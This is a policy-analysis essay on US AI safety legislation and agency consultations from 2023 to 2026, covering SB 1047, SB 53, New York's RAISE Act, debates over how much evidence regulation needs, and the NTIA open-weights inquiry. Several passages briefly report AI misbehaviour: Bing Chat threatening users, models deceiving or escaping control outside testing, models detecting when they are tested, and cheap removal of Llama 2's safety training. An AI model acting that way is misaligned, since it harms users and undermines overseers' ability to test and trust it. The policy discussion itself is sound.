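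On the same day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener asking him to put the bill "aside for further study and consideration" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the tests the bill relied on did not yet exist. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and thought the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also argued that developers who could be liable for misuse would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off.

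Lofgren disputed the remedy and also the danger, or at least the evidence for it. She did not dispute that AGI was possible. She was mistaken about the shutdown rule, which applied only to model copies under the developer's control.

Wiener pointed this out four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He also wrote that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind were "not the focus of this legislation", and that the bill dealt with tangible threats such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. In June the Assembly committee's staff had recommended the bill as a framework for oversight given the possibility of human extinction. Wiener's description fits most of the bill's text better than the staff's does, but the clause on models acting with little oversight covers more than misuse by people. He answered Lofgren's point about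 missing standards by arguing that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never legislate.

Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna, who had asked witnesses about AGI timelines in 2023, then wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Lofgren told the governor that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Opponents most readily quoted the members' view that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what their users did.

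Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, made the most explicit use of expert disagreement in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They wrote that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions" and that the law therefore lacked an evidentiary basis. The conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers can disagree about how to classify risks and still agree that a model which helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous. The members made a better argument in the same paragraph, that tests and benchmarks were too immature for a law to depend on them.

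A footnote in that letter is the closest any of these documents came to disputing that AGI is feasible. The members wrote that statistical analysis had debunked a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The paper they cited argued that apparently sudden leaps in ability often come from how researchers score tests. It did not show that the models weren't improving, and steady improvement would make dangerous abilities easier to foresee.

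Industry groups disputed the danger more flatly. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently" and so pose no existential threat. That finding has some bearing on loss of control, but someone seeking help with a weapon doesn't need a model that learns independently. The groups mainly objected that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse.

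Companies that build frontier models could discuss the bill without denying that the models might be dangerous. In its 21 August letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) first recalled that its founders' goal was safe AGI, then argued for federal regulation. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement (Fortune, 2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead.

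The best-known scientists who opposed SB 1047 made their case mainly in the press and on social media. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill "well-meaning" in *Fortune* but warned that its penalties and restrictions on open models would harm innovation across the country, according to a Chamber of Commerce text on Public Now. She was also starting a company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, though that doesn't show her view was insincere. Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, argued in essays that lawmakers should regulate applications, because the same motor can go into a blender or a bomb. Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta, also objected to regulating research and development, but unlike Li and Ng he based his opposition on the danger being unreal, calling the existential risk behind the bill an illusion.

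### Newsom's two objections

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, with 48 votes in favour according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate approved the final text the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention AGI, open models or liability, although earlier that month he had told a software conference that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source developers.

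Newsom's first objection was about evidence. He wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so this standard would allow a law before any harm occurred if measurements supported the forecast. But he also praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and state bills on "specific, known risks". The bill's supporters would have struggled to meet this stricter standard before a disaster unless laboratory tests counted as demonstrating a risk. Newsom did not say which standard he meant or how much evidence would be enough.

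Newsom's second objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the same point in April. It may be right, but Newsom offered no evidence for it, although he had just asked the legislature for evidence. It is also a reason to regulate more models, and extending the bill to small developers would have drawn much stronger complaints about innovation. Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

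When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced that academics including Li would help lead an analysis of the risks and abilities of leading models, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Lofgren welcomed the veto, repeating that any framework "should be based on empirical data".

### SB 53: disclosure instead of a limit on release

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. In April the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025). The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. In July, after Newsom's experts had published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Wiener added duties for developers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating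 New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 "largely a transparency law". Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before releasing it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their own models. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown rule, yearly audits and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but the state does not decide how cautious the framework has to be.

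SB 53 covers some of the behaviour that worries people who expect AGI. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, critical safety incidents include certain cases in which a developer loses control of a model or a model uses deceptive techniques outside testing. Developers must report these incidents to the state even if people disagree about what they imply about AGI.

Legislators continued to cite expert warnings. In *CalCompute* (2025), prepared for a July hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated as fact that frontier models "pose serious catastrophic risks". In September, in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they described SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent harms "that many experts have warned of". Neither phrase conveys that other experts disagreed. The law itself depended less on the warnings, because its findings drew on the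 report by Newsom's panel and most of its duties were process regulation.

Some advocates thought the compromise was too weak. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that if a company's disclosures revealed an imminent catastrophe, the government would also need legal power to respond.

### New York's RAISE Act

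New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 reached its final form. Like SB 1047, it applied only to large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It also kept SB 1047's rule against releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

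Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. They made the changes in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
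| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, fines for a model that only just crossed the bill's threshold would have been about $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts New York's legislature first chose. Neither state's law bases any duty on whether a system counts as AGI or on when experts expect AGI to arrive.

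## How much evidence a law should need: the debate of 2024 and 2025

Seventeen academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for laws based on empirical evidence. They wrote that AI researchers disagreed about which risks to put first, whether or when those risks would occur, and who should be responsible for them. They also wrote that if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", but they did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be.

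The statement became part of a wider argument for waiting. Roughly, the argument is that costly rules need a proven danger, that nobody has proved this one because experts disagree about it, and that waiting will bring the proof if the danger is real. Bommasani and colleagues did not go that far. They also asked for developers to disclose more, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted a system for detecting dangerous abilities "as soon as possible".

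### Can anyone put a probability on AGI risk?

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a danger is unproven, as the cigarette hearings of 1965 made clear. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

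There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate its probability, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without anyone having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model linking an impact's energy to its frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

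That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better if the two answer different questions, and about 100,000 if they answer the same ones. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare disasters can therefore have an excellent record.

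Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development or open models because of estimates of AGI risk. In their view, a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful".

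This is a good reason not to treat 3% or 12% as a measurement, but it doesn't show which policy is best. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about something without precedent. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit freedom. That rule is defensible, but it rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and people who bear the risk of an unregulated technology have not all agreed to it either.

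Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The White House made a similar recommendation in 2016, as did Helen Toner in September 2024.

### Marginal risk as a condition for new laws

Bommasani and colleagues recommended studying AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. A chatbot adds almost no risk by giving poison-making instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, but it may add a lot if it can also correct a novice's mistakes at each step. This comparison is a sensible way to direct research.

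Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he wrote that the United States should depart from its existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He thought discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical and cited the academics in support. As an example of a false alarm, he said people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run much stronger models for years with little effect on security threats. He also said he had seen no meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 presidential election.

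These examples are some evidence against the people who raised the alarms, and a strict law based on fears about GPT-2 would have been a mistake. But SB 1047 targeted models much more powerful than GPT-2. Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, to argue that a record of safety does not guarantee future safety.

Casado also claimed more support from the academics than they had given. They wanted transparency partly to find out what the marginal risks were. Under Casado's condition, a government could not require new disclosures until it already knew what they were supposed to reveal.

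Fortune (2024) reported him saying that, as a venture capitalist, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation", and that he had been driving it in the fight over SB 1047. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. His firm, a16z, still uses marginal risk as a test. It says in an introduction to its podcast with Casado, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, that any new laws should be based on evidence and define marginal risks clearly.

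### Who produces the evidence

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues challenged the idea that governments will get proof if they wait. They argued that the evidence available to governments is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

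A policy that relies only on existing evidence will also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure. For example, researchers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements by a language model, but they have more trouble detecting subtle associations it makes with particular groups.

Companies also have a legal reason not to look too closely for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company. If no law requires a company to document dangers, it may be legally safer not to write them down.

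The California Report cites a 2024 index in which 14 large developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and only 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release.

Some of the biases may make AI look more dangerous rather than safer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to start forecasting its dangers, and that people often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world. So the evidence could understate or overstate the danger, and waiting alone wouldn't correct it.

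Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing between substantive and process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, such as a ban or a limit on AI systems, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because disclosure, testing and reporting give governments better evidence. They list 15 measures, including a government AI institute, registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, its AI Safety Institute. California later adopted several of them in SB 53.

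They expect two objections. One is that the measures would burden developers, and they answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. That answer is weaker for some measures, such as one that would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. This measure regulates process, but it could lead to expensive lawsuits, and liability was one of the main things SB 1047's opponents feared.

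The other objection is that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the reports persuasive, and that evidence is supposed to influence lawmakers in this way. The reply is reasonable, though it assumes that lawmakers would read the reports fairly.

### Quotations from 1965, 1990 and 2024

Casper and colleagues also suspect that some calls for more evidence are meant to cause delay. They print three statements with the subjects blanked out and ask readers to guess whether each came from the debate over tobacco, climate or AI. One is the cancer doctor's 1965 call for "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the scientific base was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, from 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom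 that the risks might justify SB 1047's precautions, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

The three statements sound alike, but whether each was reasonable depends on what people knew at the time. Singer had firmer grounds for stressing uncertainty than the doctor did, because Singer wrote before the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate, while the doctor testified after the Surgeon General's committee had reported. In 2024 no consensus body had concluded that AI models would cause the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone could have made any of the three statements honestly or because they were paid to. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

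Casper and colleagues have a more specific complaint about the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues. The statement listed its seventeen signatories only by their universities and research institutes, but five of them also had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies, among them World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the signatories added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal. Casper and colleagues thought the note inadequate because it did not name the companies.

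The signatories gave a fuller answer in July 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), all seventeen published a paper in *Science* with three other scholars. That paper lists the company positions of Li, Liang and Stoica, as well as some that Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta. It lists none for Pineau or Varoquaux.

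The complaint was fair, since readers should know who might gain from a call for caution about regulation. But it isn't evidence that any company paid for or influenced the statement, and a company trying only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to ask for transparency requirements.

### The California Report's historical cases

The group Newsom had asked to study the question published the California Report on 17 June 2025, after receiving more than 60 submissions on a draft. Li was one of the group's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani was again a lead writer. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk and, citing Casper and colleagues, adopt policies that generate evidence. They do not endorse any bill, and they leave open whether and when anyone will build AGI.

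The most important argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is that governments can use simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. The report points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous harm. This responds to the strictest reading of Newsom's veto message, under which a law would require demonstrated harm.

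Some participants in the debate use the internet to argue that early decisions are hard to reverse. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a worm written by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the network's security weaknesses remained when it became commercial, and by then they were very hard to remove.

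(The estimate of what this costs is confusing. Bommasani and colleagues write that it costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then cite losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP. That would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year.)

The case for disclosure draws on the example of the tobacco companies, which hid their research and later had to pay for doing so. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, agreeing to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues infer that disclosure can also protect careful companies, because they would face less risk of lawsuits if the public could see their safety practices.

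The oil industry's private climate research also supports the recommendations that independent experts check companies' assessments and that governments take projections seriously. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, which estimated that unchecked climate change could cost between 5% and 20% of GDP a year and that cutting emissions would cost about 1%. Economists such as William Nordhaus objected that Stern's result depended heavily on how much weight he gave to people living far in the future.

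These cases help more with deciding what a law should do than with deciding whether to pass one. In all three, acting earlier looks right in hindsight. The report also describes cases in which regulation worked, including seat belts and building codes. It has no case in which a government regulated early against a danger that never appeared, so it can't show how often early action is a mistake. Some people who commented on the draft also complained that it left out failed policies. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco and oil companies' motives.

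### Inductive risk

More data about AI could not settle the dispute over Stern's estimate or the question of who should bear the burden of proof, because both depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much certainty they should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. A mistake about a drug could kill people, so someone checking that it doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

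Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make value judgements before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous leads to more false alarms, and leaving them out leads to more missed dangers, so scientists have to choose between these risks. AI researchers face a similar choice when a model gives a novice some correct and some wrong steps towards making a pathogen. Whether they count that as dangerous help depends partly on which mistake they would rather make.

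In her later work, Douglas also argued that values can help people decide how much evidence is enough, but aren't themselves evidence. A legislator may reasonably ask for less proof because a disaster would be terrible, but can't conclude from this that the disaster is likely.

Lawmakers can err by regulating a harmless technology or by failing to regulate a dangerous one. If a rule imposes little burden, the first mistake does little harm, so weaker evidence can justify the rule. This is why Casper and colleagues treat reporting differently from licensing. It also fits the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues, which reserved its high standard of evidence for highly committal policy.

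### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous AI system would cause 200 units of harm if the government had not prepared for it. Reporting duties cost 1 unit and reduce the harm by 30%. Licensing costs 20 units and reduces it by 60%. The government has to pay for either policy whether or not the danger is real.

If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost is 200*p* for waiting, 1 + 140*p* for reporting, and 20 + 80*p* for licensing.

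| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting | Reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 21.6 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| 40% | 80.0 | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Reporting has a lower expected cost than waiting when the probability *p* is above about 1.7% (60*p* > 1). Licensing has a lower expected cost than reporting when *p* is above about 32% (60*p* > 19).

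An expert who estimates 2% and one who estimates 40% therefore disagree about licensing, but both should support reporting, so a committee that heard from them could pass a reporting law without deciding who was right.

The best choice also depends on which options the committee considers. If it compared licensing only with doing nothing, licensing would be the better option above about 17%, and someone who put the probability at 20% would vote for it. If reporting were also available, the same person should choose reporting.

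### What happens when the numbers change

A small change in the assumptions could end the agreement on reporting, because the expert who says 2% gains only 0.2 units from it. If reporting cost 3 units and reduced the harm by 10%, it would be better than waiting only for experts who put the probability above 15%. Either change is plausible. The California Report notes that compliance with mandatory reporting can be low, as it has been for adverse reactions to vaccines. Reports also prevent little harm if nobody acts on them. On costs, the California Report cites an estimate that the federal system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be much larger.

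The losses from licensing are at least as uncertain. If delays to new medicines and other benefits raised them from 20 units to 60, licensing would beat reporting only if the probability of disaster were above about 98%. Both experts would then oppose licensing, although they would still disagree about the danger. Legislators who argue only about the probability of disaster may be missing a larger disagreement about the losses a rule would cause.

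Changing the size of the harm has an even larger effect. If it were 20,000 units, licensing would beat reporting above a probability of about 0.32%, which is below the superforecasters' median for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such calculations in policy because anyone can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough harm. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

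The objection is a good reason to distrust a single answer, but a legislator who waits is also betting that the probability is low, that the rules wouldn't work or that they would cost too much. The calculation at least shows which of these the legislator is relying on.

The example also assumes that the government cannot change its policy later. If reporting instead reveals in time whether the danger is real, and the government introduces licensing only if it is, the expected cost is 1 + 100*p*, or 3 units for the expert who says 2% and 41 for the one who says 40%. For both experts, this is lower than the expected cost of any of the original policies. So the possibility of learning more gives even the more worried expert a reason to delay licensing.

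If the evidence were certain to arrive without a reporting law, waiting would be best, since it would save the 1 unit. But the experts need different levels of confidence that it will arrive. Assuming the full harm occurs without the evidence, the expert who says 2% should wait only if the evidence has more than a 50% chance of arriving without a law. For the expert who says 40%, the chance must be above 97.5%.

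Between the veto and the California Report, companies published some evidence without a law requiring it. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies chose their own tests and decided what to publish. The California Report warns that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the danger.

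The 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint for using such evidence, which matched possible conditions, such as a model having a particular ability, to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer observed that this closely resembled "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to adopt specific safeguards if a model reaches a specified ability. People who expect that ability never to appear can agree to the safeguards because they don't expect to need them.

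Transformer's writer doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises under competitive pressure, but also thought it was too early for governments to write the triggers themselves. As a compromise, the writer proposed requiring companies to set their own triggers and follow them. In 2025, SB 53 similarly required large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

This approach works only if the response comes quickly. Transformer warned that if lawmakers waited for a model to cross a dangerous threshold and then took 24 months to legislate, they might be too late. In the worked example, licensing reduces the harm by 60% if introduced immediately. If licensing introduced after the danger appeared would reduce the harm by less than 46%, the expert who says 40% would do better to introduce it immediately.

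## Public comments to United States agencies, 2023 to 2026

While Californians argued about how much evidence a law should need, federal agencies were asking the public for evidence on AI. Two of their inquiries show how the government handled claims about AGI. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked about AI models that anyone can download, and in 2025 the White House asked what a national AI plan should include. Neither inquiry proposed a rule, so the government had no legal duty to answer objections, as it does in notice-and-comment rulemaking.

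### What commenters disputed about open weights

On 30 October 2023 President Biden directed the Commerce Department, in an executive order, to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

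In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on AI models whose weights are widely available. It received 332 and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

The executive order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wrote mainly about losing human control. MIRI conceded in its summary, *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), that existing systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks. But it argued that developers could not reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards,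 and that nobody could reverse a release. The Center for AI Policy (2024), an advocacy group, asked the government to improve its forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from spreading.

Most of the commenters whom NTIA quotes, including Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and Mozilla, wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups asked for "clear evidence of marginal risks" in a joint *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024). Commenters who accepted this standard still disagreed about what it implied. The software company Databricks thought companies should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the risks from biological models were serious enough that the government should prepare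 export controls, though not yet impose them. It pointed to Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect people.

OpenAI told NTIA that there is "scholarly disagreement on how likely and how soon such risks will arise", referring to catastrophic risks from more advanced systems. NTIA quotes the comment in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of its report. OpenAI still wanted developers to become more careful about whether and how to release models as the stakes rose. This approach would leave release decisions with the developers.

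Commenters also disagreed about how far open models trailed the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep private. The Center for AI Policy estimated 18 months, and the health technology company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, thought the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate. The gap matters because open models will probably be able to do next what closed models can do now, and researchers can measure it, unlike the date of AGI. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA called the gap the "policymaking runway". Eighteen months might be long enough to write a rule, but six probably would not be.

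### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the models and prepare to act. It argued that a ban would cut off the research that could supply better evidence. It also thought that restrictions would burden developers heavily, so the government should need "significant evidence of risk" before imposing them. Finally, it thought the risks would remain if other countries allowed release.

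NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risks from closed models, from older technologies and smaller models, and from open models already in circulation. The last condition makes sense for a single release, since banning a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. It works less well over a series of releases, because the total risk could become large even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

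NTIA mostly set aside loss of control, the danger most closely tied to AGI, in an endnote. It called the risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently, and wrote that it could not yet discuss the subject in depth. Its description of agents was reasonable in mid-2024 but is now out of date. NTIA also noted that open models could increase the risk, because users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended.

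For each risk, NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs, set thresholds and list possible responses in advance. Its weapons example considers how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the task still took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would not need to act. Officials could use this approach without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

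NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in its plan. The government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and proof of danger might come only after a model's release. NTIA called the evidence inconclusive in both directions, but its plan in practice let releases continue. That risked a mistake the government could not undo, whereas a mistaken ban would lose some research but could be lifted. To address the weaknesses, NTIA proposed testing the best closed models as an early warning and compelling audits where appropriate. This could work if the government built the capacity and the gap between closed and open models stayed long enough for it to act. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA reported.

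### AGI timelines in the AI Action Plan comments

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested public comments on what its new AI Action Plan should contain. AI companies, business associations, think tanks and news publishers had responded by the 15 March deadline, according to Just Security.

Anthropic (2025) was the most specific about dates, writing in its filing of 6 March that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as a system that equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and can answer questions and operate computers and laboratory equipment. This is a higher bar than the usual definition of AGI, a term Anthropic did not rely on.

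Anthropic also wrote in its filing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The two statements are compatible if late 2026 is the earliest plausible date. But in its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, presenting the earliest date as the expected one. The newsletter Transformer quoted this firmer version in *What AI companies want from Trump*. A legislator who relied on the press would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it had been in its filing.

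Anthropic cited "current research trajectories" and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as support for its dates. The forecast can't be judged before the end of 2027. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but Anthropic's definition requires comparable ability in most disciplines.

In its filing of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" but gave no date. The same sentence mentions 2030, but only in reference to China's ambition to overtake the United States. As evidence of progress, OpenAI wrote that computers once took about 20 years to beat people on a new benchmark and now take one or two. This shows that AI is improving faster on the tests researchers devise, but not how many abilities those tests leave out. OpenAI's public announcement was vaguer than the filing, referring to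 "AI as it advances" where the filing refers to people's freedom to benefit from AGI.

The company had stressed disagreement about catastrophic risks in 2024 and was now confident about progress. These positions are consistent, and both suited its desire for freedom to build. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which wants stronger AI rules, also expected rapid progress. It told the White House that AI's abilities would grow more during Trump's term than they had in the past several years.

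Anthropic and OpenAI had similar expectations about powerful AI but recommended different policies. OpenAI wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to be exempt from state laws on frontier model security. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build its own capacity to test models for national security risks, and tighten export controls on chips. It supported compulsory testing only if evidence showed critical risks, and thought the government first had to be able to produce that evidence. Both companies also asked for more energy infrastructure and more use of AI by federal agencies, so the expectation that powerful AI would arrive early also strengthened the case for policies that would benefit them commercially.

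Explicit doubts about such forecasts are easier to find in the 2024 inquiry. NTIA used the word "speculative" there. One commenter in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* wanted solid evidence for any intervention, so that policymakers would not react to "unfounded AI fears".

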